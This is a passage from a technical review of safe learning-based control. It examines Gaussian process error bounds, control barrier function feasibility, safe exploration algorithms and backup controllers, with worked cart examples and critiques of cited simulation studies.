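Setting the norm limit B too high is safe, but it widens the uncertainty interval by an amount that depends on the method. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares a Gaussian process bound with one that uses convex optimisation to find the tightest interval consistent with the data, the norm limit and a limit on the noise. For measurements on a grid with strong noise, doubling the norm limit widened the Gaussian process interval from 1,090 to 2,158, but the optimised interval only from 20.3 to 24.4. Doubling the noise limit widened the optimised interval more,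 to 36.4. With the optimised bound, a designer can therefore choose a generous norm limit and should put more effort into measuring the noise.

In their 2025 paper on safe exploration in these function spaces, Tokmak and co-workers estimate the norm from data. Any guarantee for such an estimate needs an assumption about how the function behaves between measurements, so the designer has to justify that assumption instead of a chosen value for the norm.

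### When the noise is not Gaussian

Real measurement noise is often not Gaussian, because engineers filter out outliers and physical limits bound the errors. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derive bounds for noise that has a mean of zero and never exceeds a known value σ_v. They split the error into two parts. One part would remain if the measurements were exact, and the other comes from noise passing through the regression weights w(x). With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error at a given state is at most

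s(x)√(B² − c*) + σ_v‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)).

A quadratic program computes c*, a lower bound on how much of the squared norm the data already account for. The formula doesn't contain γ, and the designer may choose any noise variance for the regression.

Reed and colleagues also use deep kernels, in which a neural network transforms the state before a squared exponential kernel compares it with other states. The table gives the average size of each bound at 95% over 10,000 test points. The noise was at most 0.1 for the linear system and 0.2 for the car.

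| System and kernel | Actual error | Reed and colleagues | Chowdhury and Gopalan | Srinivas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 state components, squared exponential | 0.06 | 0.57 | 7.53 | 350 |
| Linear, 2 state components, deep kernel | 0.04 | 0.15 | 3.66 | 141 |
| Car, 5 state components, squared exponential | 0.51 | 5.60 | 22.63 | 3,475 |
| Car, 5 state components, deep kernel | 0.06 | 0.46 | 6.82 | 581 |

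The actual errors are those of the regression by Reed and colleagues. When they computed barrier functions for a simulated pendulum, their tighter bound certified a 99.9% probability of safety over ten steps, with 95% confidence in the model, while an earlier bound for bounded noise certified 0%.

The deep kernels depend on an assumption that is hard to check. Reed and colleagues use the same B as for the ordinary kernel, reasoning that a well-behaved network shouldn't increase the norm. But if the network maps two different states to the same point, every function in the resulting space has the same value at both. If the true dynamics differ between those states, the space doesn't contain them, and no B is large enough.

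The 95% confidence is also weaker than it looks, because a result that Reed and colleagues call uniform holds, as printed, only at each state separately. A union bound over 1,000 states would make the noise term 1.7 times as large, and the designer would still have to cover the states in between. Reed and colleagues also give a deterministic bound, which replaces the noise term with its worst case, σ_v Σ|wᵢ(x)|. This bound holds at all states at once and allows measurement points that depend on earlier noise, as they do during exploration. For the linear system with the squared exponential kernel, it averages 0.86 instead of 0.57. In the pendulum example, it certified a 92.3% probability of safety for one step, but the same formula gives only about 23% for ten steps.

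## What can be done when no action passes?

Every guarantee so far assumes the controller can find an action that satisfies its constraint. Early in learning there may be no such action, even for a machine with unlimited power, because a stronger action also amplifies the effect of any error in the estimated input gain.

Take the cart at 0.6 metres again, with its original uncertainty in the drift, but raise the standard deviation of the gain from 0.1 to 0.8. At a threshold of 95%, an action passes if

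0.15 − u ≥ 1.645 √(0.04 + 0.64u²).

An action of zero fails, as before. Reversing first brings the two sides closer, to 0.45 and 0.514 at u = −0.3, but then they move apart, to 1.15 and 1.357 at u = −1. No value of u passes. The action most likely to reach the margin is u = −0.42, with a probability of 92.8%.

The left side, plotted against reverse speed, is a straight line that rises by 1 for each metre per second. The right side is a slice through the cone of the second-order cone constraint. It curves near zero and then approaches a line with a slope of 1.645 × 0.8, or 1.32. Because this slope is greater than 1, commanding more reverse eventually raises the required allowance faster than it raises the mean CBC. Under this model, the gain has an 11% probability of being negative, in which case a reverse command drives the cart forward. A very large reverse command is safe only if the gain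 is positive, so its probability of passing tends to 89% as the command grows.

The table shows how the admitted actions disappear as the gain becomes more uncertain.

| Standard deviation of the gain | Slope of the cone | Admitted u, no speed limit (m/s) | Admitted u, limit of 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.180 or lower | −0.25 to −0.180 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | −0.206 or lower | −0.25 to −0.206 |
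| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.279 or lower | None |
| 0.65 | 1.07 | −1.755 to −0.341 | None |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | None | None |

The limit on the motor lowers the largest tolerable standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.55. Lowering the probability threshold raises it. At a 90% threshold, the cart with a standard deviation of 0.8 and no speed limit could use any u between −5.72 and −0.15, but the designer would accept twice the failure probability.

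### What the data have to reveal

Let m₀ be the amount by which the mean CBC exceeds the margin when the action is zero, and s₀ the standard deviation of the CBC there. Let ḡ and s_g be the mean and standard deviation of the gain. If m₀ is not negative and the errors in drift and gain are independent, some action passes exactly when

(m₀/s₀)² + (ḡ/s_g)² ≥ c².

For the cart, the left side is 2.13 and c² is 2.71. If m₀ is negative, as it is for the cart at 0.9 metres (−0.15) and for the pendulum that needs torque to stay safe, |ḡ|/s_g has to exceed c by itself. Close to the boundary, therefore, whether a safe action exists can depend entirely on how precisely the controller has estimated the effect of its actions.

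Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition of this kind for any number of inputs. It comes from *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, where "pointwise" means that the program has a solution at one particular time step. Let the vector w contain the estimated effect of each input on ḣ, let Σ̄ be the covariance matrix of these effects, and let β be the multiplier on the standard deviation. The program has a solution if the matrix

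β²Σ̄ − wwᵀ

has a negative eigenvalue. Call its smallest eigenvalue λ† and the matching unit eigenvector e†. Multiplying the matrix by a direction e on both sides gives β²eᵀΣ̄e − (wᵀe)², which is negative when the expected effect of acting along e is more than β standard deviations from zero. Any sufficiently large action along such a direction passes, provided that it has the sign that raises h.

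Suppose the cart gets a second, weaker motor, whose gain has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first motor's mean gain is 1.25 standard deviations from zero, but the second motor's is 2.5, which is enough at 95%. The eigenvector e† gives the second motor about 2.2 times the weight of the first. The controller needs an accurate estimate of the effect of acting in one direction that can keep the machine safe, not of the effect of every input.

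A negative λ† is sufficient but not necessary for the program to have a solution. Castañeda and colleagues remark that without it, the program has a solution only if an action close to zero passes. The cart with a standard deviation of 0.65 is a counterexample, since u = 0 fails and u = −0.5 passes. But Castañeda and colleagues have a good reason not to rely on such cases, because if the uncertainties stay the same, that cart would have no admitted action after moving 4 centimetres closer to the end. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) analyses feasibility for barrier functions of higher relative degree.

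### Collecting data before feasibility is lost

A controller that pursues a goal often fails to collect the data it will need later. A car accelerating towards its set speed applies a similar wheel force for long periods, so the effect of that force can't be separated from drag in its readings. The boat had the same problem with the current and its worn propeller. When the car then comes up behind a slower one and has to brake, its estimate of the effect of braking may be too uncertain for any action to pass.

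The algorithm of Castañeda and colleagues monitors λ† to prevent this. The designer picks a trigger level ε slightly below zero, and the controller repeats these steps:

1. Compute λ† at the current state from the current posterior.
2. If λ† is below ε, apply the solution of the second-order cone program.
3. Otherwise, apply a sufficiently large action along e†, measure the response and add it to the data.
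4. In either case, also record a measurement at regular intervals, to improve performance.

Because ε is negative, a safe direction still exists when λ† reaches ε. The action in step 3 therefore satisfies the same safety constraint as any other admitted action, and the system remains certified while it gathers the missing data.

The aim is a recursively feasible controller, meaning that if the program has a solution at the start, the controller's actions ensure that it has one at every later step. Castañeda and colleagues prove that their controller does this, and conclude that the state stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability covers the whole motion because they use a uniform error bound, but only while the equation of motion has a unique solution under the switching controller. They prove that this period has positive length but give no minimum.

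The theorem requires h to be a valid barrier function for the real machine, even though the designer derives it from an approximate model. λ† must be negative at the start, which requires a good approximate model or some data from nearby states. The action must affect ḣ at every state, the estimate w must never become zero, and a new measurement must not turn w perpendicular to the old safe direction. A designer can't check the last two conditions in advance because they depend on estimates from future data. The error bound also requires a known limit on the norm of the modelling error.

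The theorem also assumes no limit on the size of an action. In the proof, the controller can always reduce the uncertainty along e† enough by taking a sufficiently large action. Even without a new measurement, the required action can be extreme when λ† is close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.6, λ† for the cart is −0.026, so a safe action exists at 0.9 metres, but it means reversing at 11.8 metres per second. With a standard deviation of 0.1, reversing at 0.49 metres per second is enough.

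The multiplier β makes the condition even stricter. Castañeda and colleagues take β from the frequentist bound of Srinivas and colleagues, which gave a value of 730 in the earlier comparison of error bounds. At that value, the standard deviation of the gain would have to be below 0.14% of its mean.

The algorithm was tested in a simulation of adaptive cruise control with uncertain mass and rolling resistance. The car started at 20 metres per second, 100 metres behind a car travelling at 14 metres per second. Its set speed was 24 metres per second, and it had to keep a gap in metres of at least 1.8 times its speed in metres per second. A quadratic program that treated the approximate model as exact violated the gap requirement. So did the cone program when it took measurements only at regular intervals, because λ† became positive early on and the program had no solution once the gap neared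 its minimum. The full algorithm kept the required gap without any prior data, but it occasionally braked the car while the road ahead was clear, to collect data on how the car responds to braking. With an informative dataset from the start, it didn't need this extra braking.

### Limiting the size of the test action

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, object that earlier event-triggered methods may need arbitrarily large actions, and may trigger infinitely many updates in a finite time. The method of Castañeda and colleagues rules out neither. Lederer and colleagues avoid both problems for a narrower class of systems,

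ẋ = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u),

where the designer knows the matrix A and the vector b, and has a positive lower bound g̲ on the gain g. The safe direction is then known from the start, and the controller has to learn only how strongly the action works.

Their feasibility condition is

μ_g(x)/(√β_g σ_g(x)) > 1,

where μ_g and σ_g are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the gain and √β_g is the multiplier. For a single input, this is equivalent to a negative λ†. The controller updates the model when the ratio falls to 1 + ε, and chooses the test action so that the ratio afterwards is at least 1 + ε + γ. Keeping the ratio above 1 also limits the actions that safety requires. A ratio of 1.2 would reduce the cart's reverse speed at 0.9 metres from 11.8 to 1.2 metres per second.

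The size of the test action follows from the posterior variance. If the gain and the drift have prior standard deviations s_g and s_f, and the noise has standard deviation σ, one measurement under the action u reduces the variance of the gain at that state to

s_g²(s_f² + σ²)/(s_f² + σ² + u²s_g²).

An action of zero leaves the variance unchanged. If the estimated gain stays at 1, a command of 0.24 metres per second raises the ratio to 1 for the cart with s_g = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, and a command of 0.56 raises it to 1.7. When the ordinary safe action is smaller than the required test action, the controller increases it in the safe direction. The larger action still satisfies the safety constraint, so this system also remains certified while it learns.

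The printed threshold for the test action contains two errors. First, it omits a division by s_g that follows from the variance inequality in the proof. In the cruise-control simulation, s_g is 0.0004, so including the division makes the threshold 2,500 times larger. Second, the proof guarantees a ratio of only ε + γ after an update, because the estimated gain may be below the true gain. The simulation uses values of 0.2 and 0.5, which give a ratio of 0.7, and this is too low. Replacing 1 + ε + γ with 2 + ε + γ throughout fixes the second error.

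For functions drawn from the Gaussian process prior, the theorem guarantees safety between two updates with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to the N-th update with probability at least 1 − Nδ. The time between updates is at least γ divided by the Lipschitz constant of the ratio along the motion. A second version covers controllers that hold each action for a fixed time. It tightens the safety constraint and requires an actuator strong enough for both the test action and the largest safety correction.

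The lower bound g̲ is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because with a strong enough motor it ensures that a safe action exists even without any data. If the cart's designer knew that the gain was at least 0.5, every reverse command above 0.36 metres per second would pass at 95%, however uncertain the model was about the exact gain. Learning would then mainly reduce how hard the machine has to act.

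In their cruise-control simulation, the gain varied with speed and the controller started with one training point. It kept the required gap using 116 measurements and stopped collecting data after about 13 seconds. A controller that updated at regular intervals without the test actions had no allowed action left after about 6 seconds, and then failed to keep the required gap. When each action was held for 0.01 seconds, the algorithm triggered 77 updates and kept a larger gap.

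The simulation used δ = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability is 1 − 0.77 = 23% for a run with 77 updates. For 116 updates, the bound is 1 − 1.16, which is negative and guarantees nothing. A smaller δ would fix this with little drawback. The prior is harder to defend because it gives the gain a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0004, while the simulated gain reaches 0.0018, or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The theorem assumes that the function is drawn from this prior, but a draw with such a high gain is very unlikely.

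### Exploring after feasibility is lost

Both of these algorithms need a safe direction at the start. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its model may begin with a mean of zero for the drift and the gain, which gives the controller no initial information about which direction to push.

For each action, an error bound gives a lowest and a highest plausible value of ḣ. The controller applies the usual filter, based on the lowest value, as long as some action satisfies it with a margin of ε/2. When none does, the controller picks the action whose highest plausible ḣ is largest, holds it for a time Δt, measures the response, updates the model and checks the filter again. Some bandit algorithms search for the maximum of an unknown function in the same way, by trying the option with the largest highest plausible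 value.

An exploratory action isn't certified, so safety depends on starting far enough from the boundary and learning fast enough. For the cart with s_g = 0.8 and commands limited to 1 metre per second, the rule picks full reverse, which has a 92% probability of reaching the margin. If the estimated gain were zero, full reverse and full forward would look equally promising, so the first test could send the cart towards the end of the track.

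The proof assumes that at every state, some permitted action really does achieve ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε. Suppose the filter has no solution. Then the chosen action's lowest plausible ḣ is at most −α(h) + ε/2, and its highest is at least −α(h) + ε, so the two are at least ε/2 apart. Every exploratory measurement therefore happens where the model is still quite uncertain. A Gaussian process can have only a limited number of such measurements, because each one reduces the remaining uncertainty. Capone and colleagues show that any number N satisfying

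N > 32β²L_h²Γ/(ε² ln(1 + σ⁻²))

is enough to make the filter feasible throughout the safe set. Here L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h, and Γ is the maximum information gain summed over the components of the state. Both β and Γ depend on N.

During one exploratory action, α(h) can fall by at most L_αL_hvΔt, where L_α is the Lipschitz constant of α and v is the top speed of the state. The machine can lose ε/2 before it reaches the boundary, so it stays safe if

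Δt < ε/(2L_αL_hvN).

The printed theorem has this inequality reversed and omits the factor of 2, but the proof uses the correct version. The theorem also requires α(h) ≥ ε at the start, a known top speed and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never leaves the safe set and collects at most N measurements. For a rough kernel whose information gain grows faster than √N, the derivation gives no finite N.

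The bound leads to very short intervals. Consider a cart with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.1, a multiplier of 4 and an information gain of 7. These values give N of about 78,000 and Δt of about a microsecond. The true requirement is stricter, because the multiplier and the information gain both increase with the number of measurements.

Capone and colleagues simulated cruise control and a quadrotor flying near the ground. They used ten initial data points, but only to fit the kernel. In the runs they describe in detail, the controller updated every 0.00001 seconds. The cruise controller explored frequently for about 6 seconds of its 100-second run and then didn't need to explore again. The quadrotor reached that point after about 2 seconds of its 50-second run, and neither system left the safe set.

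They also ran 100 simulations from different starting points at each of several update rates, comparing their bandit rule with random exploratory actions. Both failed at low rates, but the bandit rule failed less often, so the choice of test action helps even when the controller is too slow for the theorem to apply. The simulations are far from real hardware, though. The quadrotor's thrust acceleration could reach 15,000 in a model where gravity is 9.81, so actuator limits hardly mattered. Intervals of 0.00001 seconds are also far too short for computing speeds from successive positions, so a real machine would need a sensor to measure its rate of change.

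### Backup controllers and human operators

According to Capone and colleagues, most work on safe learning control assumes that a safe backup controller is available when no action passes the filter. This simpler controller takes over and can keep the machine safe without the learned model. For the cart, the backup could be a mechanical brake that always stops it within 5 centimetres.

The guarantee then depends on the backup working from the state where it takes over. The learning controller must hand over while the cart's distance from the end is still greater than 5 centimetres plus the distance it may travel before the next check. Verifying the backup requires knowledge that doesn't come from the filter's Gaussian process, such as a tested braking distance. Otherwise, the backup could fail for the same reason as the filter.

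A human operator needs more room. If the cart moves at 0.3 metres per second and the operator takes one second to apply the brake, the cart travels 35 centimetres before stopping. A handover at 0.6 metres leaves 5 centimetres to spare, but one at 0.7 metres would be too late. The controller would have to predict the loss of feasibility and alert the operator before it happens, for instance when λ† reaches a trigger level.

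A valid backup keeps the machine safe while the learning controller is inactive, but it may not gather the missing data. Holding a cart by its brake with the motor off provides no data about the motor's gain, so when the brake releases, the posterior for the gain is unchanged and the filter may still have no solution. An operator can resolve this by driving the cart back from the end with varied motor commands while the controller records the response. The operator would have to judge that those commands are safe, since the filter can't certify them.

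## What have experiments on exploration under such constraints shown?

The chance constraint determines which actions a controller may take, but not which of them would improve its model. A controller that always takes the safest allowed action can run for hours and learn almost nothing. Exploration therefore needs a second rule for choosing informative actions, and an experiment has to measure both how often the controller broke the safety limit and how much it learned by exploring.

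### Admitted and informative actions

At 0.6 metres, with its original uncertainty and a threshold of 95%, the cart may use any action up to −0.18. Suppose it measures its velocity with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. If the policy proposes zero and the controller replaces it with −0.18, the measurement reduces the variance of the input gain by 0.6%. Reversing at 1 metre per second, which the constraint also allows, would reduce it by 17%.

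A simple rule is to take the admitted action whose result the model predicts least precisely. In the matrix variate model, one measurement under the action u provides

(n/2) ln(1 + ūᵀB_k(x, x)ū/σ²)

nats of information about F (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The most informative action is therefore the one that maximises ūᵀB_kū, which the controller can compute before it acts. This search is harder than finding the nearest admitted action, because it maximises a convex function instead of minimising one, and a solver can stop at a local maximum. With a single input, the maximum lies at one end of the admitted range, so the controller only has to compare the two ends. If the cart can't exceed 1 metre per second, the ends are −1 and −0.18, and the rule picks −1.

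But full reverse takes the cart away from the end of the track, where it most needs better data. To learn about the drift there, it has to approach slowly, using actions that are each less informative. A good exploration plan has to account for where the machine will measure as well as which action it will use.

### The pendulum tests

Khojasteh and colleagues tested their constraint in simulation on the pendulum that has to stay out of the range between 22.5° and 67.5°. It started at 75°, moving down at 0.01 radians per second, and the controller picked a new torque every 0.01 seconds. Without any torque, the pendulum would have fallen into the range after about 0.16 seconds, so the controller could adjust the torque roughly 16 times before then.

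According to the fuller description by Dhiman and colleagues, the exploration policy drew a random torque between −20 and 20 with probability 10^(−k/50) at step k, and otherwise proposed zero torque. This gives an average of 22 random torques over the first 100 steps (one second), 20 of them in the first half second.

The pendulum stayed out of the forbidden range. Near the boundary, the constraint rejected negative torques, which would have pushed the pendulum in, while positive torques moved it back. Khojasteh and colleagues report that the model learned the dynamics accurately, but they show only plots of the learned and true functions and give no numerical error.

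Dhiman and colleagues repeated the test with the second-order cone program, a prior mean of zero and random covariance matrices. The pendulum again stayed safe. They write that it drops until it reaches the unsafe region and stays there, presumably meaning at the region's edge. Holding it at 67.5° takes a torque of about 9.2, so from then on the controller would apply nearly the same torque in nearly the same state, producing data that add little to the model. Most of the variety in the data must come from the first half second, when the constraint also overrides many of the random torques.

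Neither description of the pendulum experiment gives the threshold p̃, the number of runs or a comparison with another controller. The threshold matters because the Cantelli test at 99% can reject every torque up to 20 at the starting position, even with a fairly accurate model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can keep a pendulum safe while learning, but not that it can do so at a demanding threshold.

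### The car-like vehicle

The vehicle simulation by Dhiman and colleagues is more informative because it includes comparisons. The vehicle drives to a goal past two circular obstacles. Its barrier function has relative degree one, so the controller doesn't need the Cantelli multiplier.

The first experiment compared a threshold of 0.5, at which the constraint doesn't depend on the variance, with a threshold of 0.99. The true distance between the axles was 12, but the prior mean was based on a distance of 1, so the model predicted that the vehicle would turn twelve times as fast as it did. With the threshold of 0.5, the vehicle hit an obstacle. With 0.99, it slowed down when the constraint reached its limit and then turned away.

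This result clearly shows that relying on the mean can cause a collision, but it is weaker evidence for the stated probability. Dhiman and colleagues set A to 0.01 times the identity matrix and B to the identity. With a kernel of unit variance, each entry of F has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The prior mean of the steering gain is 1 and its true value is 1/12, more than nine standard deviations away, so a 99% probability computed from that prior is not reliable for this vehicle. The braking probably mattered more, since a stationary vehicle can't hit an obstacle however badly the model predicts its steering.

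The comparison also does not show whether posterior variance is a good way to set the safety allowance. A controller that added a constant allowance to the mean condition might have avoided the obstacle too. It would have been a stronger baseline if the constant had been tuned to give the same average speed.

The second experiment tested the value of learning. Both controllers used a threshold of 0.99. The true axle distance was 1, but the prior mean was based on a distance of 8. One controller updated its model every 40 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the other kept the prior. Without learning, the vehicle got stuck between the obstacles because the uncertainty was too large for the controller to satisfy the constraint. With learning, each update reduced the uncertainty, and the vehicle passed through the gap.

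The benefit of data here is greater reach, because the controller that didn't learn stayed safe but never arrived at the goal. The vehicle learned from data it collected while driving towards the goal, rather than by exploring deliberately. Dhiman and colleagues also assume that the vehicle's dynamics depend on its heading, not its position, so data from one place apply everywhere. This is reasonable on a uniform floor, but it removes much of the difficulty of safe exploration. The vehicle can learn what it needs to get through the gap while it is still on open ground, whereas the boat can learn about the current near the weir only by getting closer to it.

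### How far the usable region can grow

New data enlarge the part of the safe set that the machine can use, but not the safe set itself, which the barrier function h fixes in advance. Suppose the cart holds its position by cancelling the expected drift of 0.2 metres per second, and the uncertainty is the same everywhere on the track. At 95% and with a margin of 0.05, it can do this no closer than 38 centimetres from the end. If new data cut the standard deviations of the drift and gain to 0.05 and 0.02, it can do this as close as 13 centimetres from the end.

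The 2018 quadrotor work by Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt is an earlier example of a certified region that grows with data. According to Dhiman and colleagues, its barrier condition has relative degree one, the uncertainty affects only the drift, and the controller recomputes its action at fixed times. Knowing the input gain simplifies exploration because the controller can subtract the known effect of the action from each measurement, so every action at a given state is equally informative about the drift. The controller then only has to choose where to fly, whereas the controller of Khojasteh and colleagues must also vary its actions.

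*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how large the usable region can become. Its safety test uses a model that assigns each pair of state and action a set of possible next states, without probabilities. A feasible zone is a collection of these pairs in which every state satisfies the safety limit and every possible next state also belongs to a pair in the zone. A machine that starts in the zone can therefore stay in it even if the worst possible next state always occurs.

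The method alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Observe the true next state for every pair in that zone, then use a Lipschitz constant to rule out next states for pairs outside it.

Exploration stops when the zone no longer grows and the model no longer improves, which Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. They prove that improving the model requires some continuity assumption, because otherwise data from inside the zone would provide no information about the outside. The Gaussian process kernel has the same role in the chance-constrained method.

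Exploration in this scheme is exhaustive and doesn't favor informative actions. Yang and colleagues assume that the experimenter can start the system in any state, so they don't have to plan a route to the states where data are missing. The table shows their simulation results with the default settings. Recall is the size of the final zone as a percentage of the largest zone under the true dynamics.

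| System | State components | State-action pairs | Iterations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and velocity) | 2 | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

The pendulum's lower recall may arise because safe exploration cannot reach the rest of the zone, or because the algorithm discards too few of the possible next states. Finding the best model exactly is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation that can leave the model more uncertain than necessary.

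No constraint violations were reported in these tests. For the double integrator, however, the initial model was built by drawing a ball around each true next state, so the model's set always contained that state. The double integrator result therefore confirms that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show what happens when the initial model is wrong.

Exploration can also be very sensitive to the Lipschitz constant L, as the double integrator results show. The true value is 1.73. Recall was still 100% at 1.90 but fell to 1.08% at 2.00, so an overestimate of about 16% almost stopped exploration. The kernel-based formula gave a constant about 24 times too large for the boat's current, so a method that extends its safe region with a worst-case Lipschitz bound needs a much tighter estimate than that formula provides. The chance constraint isn't sensitive in this way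 because it uses L only to set the hold time.

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. This is risky on a real machine because the designer doesn't know the true value, and a larger zone looks like success even when the estimate is already too low.

### Choosing the control with the greatest uncertainty

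A direct way to explore safely and informatively is to pick the most uncertain option among those that pass the safety test. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) do this for systems with random disturbances. They evaluate an entire control plan before running it, rather than checking a barrier condition for each action.

The experiments start with at least one plan known to be safe. Repeated runs of a plan give estimates of the probability that the state is in the safe region at a given time, and the probability that it can return to its starting conditions. Kernel regression extends these estimates to untested plans and provides a measure of uncertainty, σ_N, with the same formula as a Gaussian process standard deviation. A plan is allowed if its estimated probabilities, minus a multiple of σ_N, are high enough. The next experiment uses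 the allowed combination of plan and measurement time with the largest σ_N. Learning stops once σ_N is below a chosen level for every allowed combination.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues require the state to be in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. This is weaker than requiring the whole trajectory to stay in the region with that probability. Suppose every run lasts 20 seconds and spends 2 of them outside the region, with the timing spread evenly so that 90% of runs are inside at any moment. The plan meets the requirement for ε = 0.1, even though every run leaves the region.

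The experiment simulated a vehicle moving within a square area, its state described by two components of position and two of velocity. Random disturbances were strongest around one point. Each plan consisted of two headings, each held for 3 seconds, followed by a return to the start. The method ran for 1,000 iterations at each of several thresholds, with the same permitted failure probability for safety and for the return. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities on 1,000 plans. The last row gives the result without a safety constraint.

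| Permitted failure probability | Error in predicted safety | Error in predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No limit | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error of 0.701 is very large. The typical error is 0.84, compared with 0.05 when the method could try any plan. Most of this error probably comes from underestimating safety, because the regression's predictions fall towards zero far from the data, and the method excludes plans with a predicted safety of zero. The table is therefore more a measure of how much of the space of plans the method could explore than of the model's accuracy for the plans it allows. For three allowed plans at the strictest threshold, Brogat-Motte and colleagues found that the predicted distributions closely matched simulated trajectories.

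The theoretical guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. For a sufficiently smooth system, the theorem assumes on the order of N³ trajectories per plan, where N is the number of plans tested. Ignoring constants, that is a billion trajectories per plan when testing 1,000 plans. The experiment used 200 simulated trajectories per plan to estimate the probabilities, with confidence multipliers set by judgement. On a physical vehicle, even 200 runs for each of 1,000 plans, at up to 20 seconds per run, could take 46 days of continuous driving.

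### Barriers learned during reinforcement learning

The designer supplies h in the methods of Khojasteh and Dhiman. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) learn a barrier function together with the policy, for stochastic systems with unknown dynamics. Their barrier has the opposite sign convention to h. It is low at the initial states and high at the unsafe ones, and it must decrease on average at every transition.

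A barrier function whose expected value never increases can bound the probability of failure over an entire run. Suppose the function is never negative, starts at 0.02 and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.02/1, or 2%. To get a similar bound from a chance constraint applied at each check, a designer has to divide the permitted failure probability among the checks.

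To test an action, the controller needs the expected value of the barrier after the next transition. Majumdar and colleagues use conditional mean embeddings, which estimate this expectation as a weighted sum of the barrier's values at next states already observed. The weights depend on how similar the current state and action are to the earlier ones, much as in the mean of a Gaussian process. If an action fails the test, the algorithm replaces it with a safe one. The reinforcement learning policy still directs exploration, so the controller chooses actions for their reward and not specifically to collect data that would improve the barrier.

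Majumdar and colleagues evaluated the algorithm on several continuous control benchmarks and conclude that the resulting policies are probabilistically safe without a loss of reward. They also state that the safety guarantee improves with more exploration, so it is weakest at the start, when the policy is least trained. An average violation count over all of training could obscure more frequent violations in the early episodes, so a separate count for those episodes would be useful.

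### How many runs a probability claim needs

A single run without a collision is only weak evidence that a controller is safe. If n independent runs have no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty runs without a violation therefore can't establish 99% safety. That would take 299 such runs, or 473 runs if one has a violation. Dhiman and colleagues repeated their model-accuracy comparison 30 times but show only individual trajectories for the control tests. These trajectories support the claim that the variance and the learning matter in the chosen scenes, but they can't confirm a 99% probability of safety.

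The runs also have to vary the dynamics, because in the Bayesian setting the threshold refers to dynamics drawn from the posterior. Repeating the test on the same pendulum with different random torques covers only one possible system. A direct test would draw a new f and g from the prior for each run and count how often the CBC falls below the required level. When the constraint is exactly Gaussian and the controller acts at its limit, this should happen in about 1% of checks at a 99% threshold. A much higher rate would mean there is an error in the formulas or the program.

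Running this test in simulation would take about five and a half minutes of optimisation for 299 runs of 100 steps, plus the time for regression, if each cone program took the 0.0109 seconds that Long and colleagues measured. The designer would then have to repeat the test with dynamics that the prior doesn't describe well, such as dry friction or a worn propeller, because the first test assumes that the prior is right.

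Tests on physical machines are needed to find errors that nobody thought to simulate. The pendulum and vehicle tests and the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Brogat-Motte and colleagues all used simulations. Khojasteh and Dhiman both left tests on real robots to future work. A simulator can supply the exact state and reset the machine after a failure, but a real robot has to estimate its state from delayed and noisy sensor readings, and violating a safety constraint may end the experiment.

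### State dimensions and computing cost

The simulated systems with published figures have between two and four state components. Their results may not carry over to larger systems, which can need far more measurements. If the region of interest is five length-scales wide in every direction and the model needs one measurement per length-scale, a system with two components needs 25 measurements and one with twelve needs about 244 million. A designer can reduce the number by building known structure into the model, as Dhiman and colleagues did by ignoring the vehicle's position.

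The grid method of Yang and colleagues becomes slow sooner. Its running time grows at most as N³M³, where N is the number of state-action pairs and M is the largest number of possible next states for a pair. The unicycle has 5.6 times as many pairs as the double integrator, which alone raises this limit by a factor of about 180. Yang and colleagues propose replacing the grid with neural networks, but their proofs of steady improvement don't cover the networks' errors.

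Training a Gaussian process on k measurements takes on the order of k³ operations, and computing each variance afterwards takes on the order of k². Brogat-Motte and colleagues needed about 32 minutes for 1,000 iterations on a laptop, including the simulations, which is acceptable when planning happens between runs. But a controller that has to act every 0.01 seconds would have 60,000 measurements after ten minutes, and the covariance matrix would fill 29 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. A computer that performs 100 billion operations per second would need about 12 minutes to factorise this matrix and then 0.036 seconds to compute each variance, which is longer than the controller has between actions.

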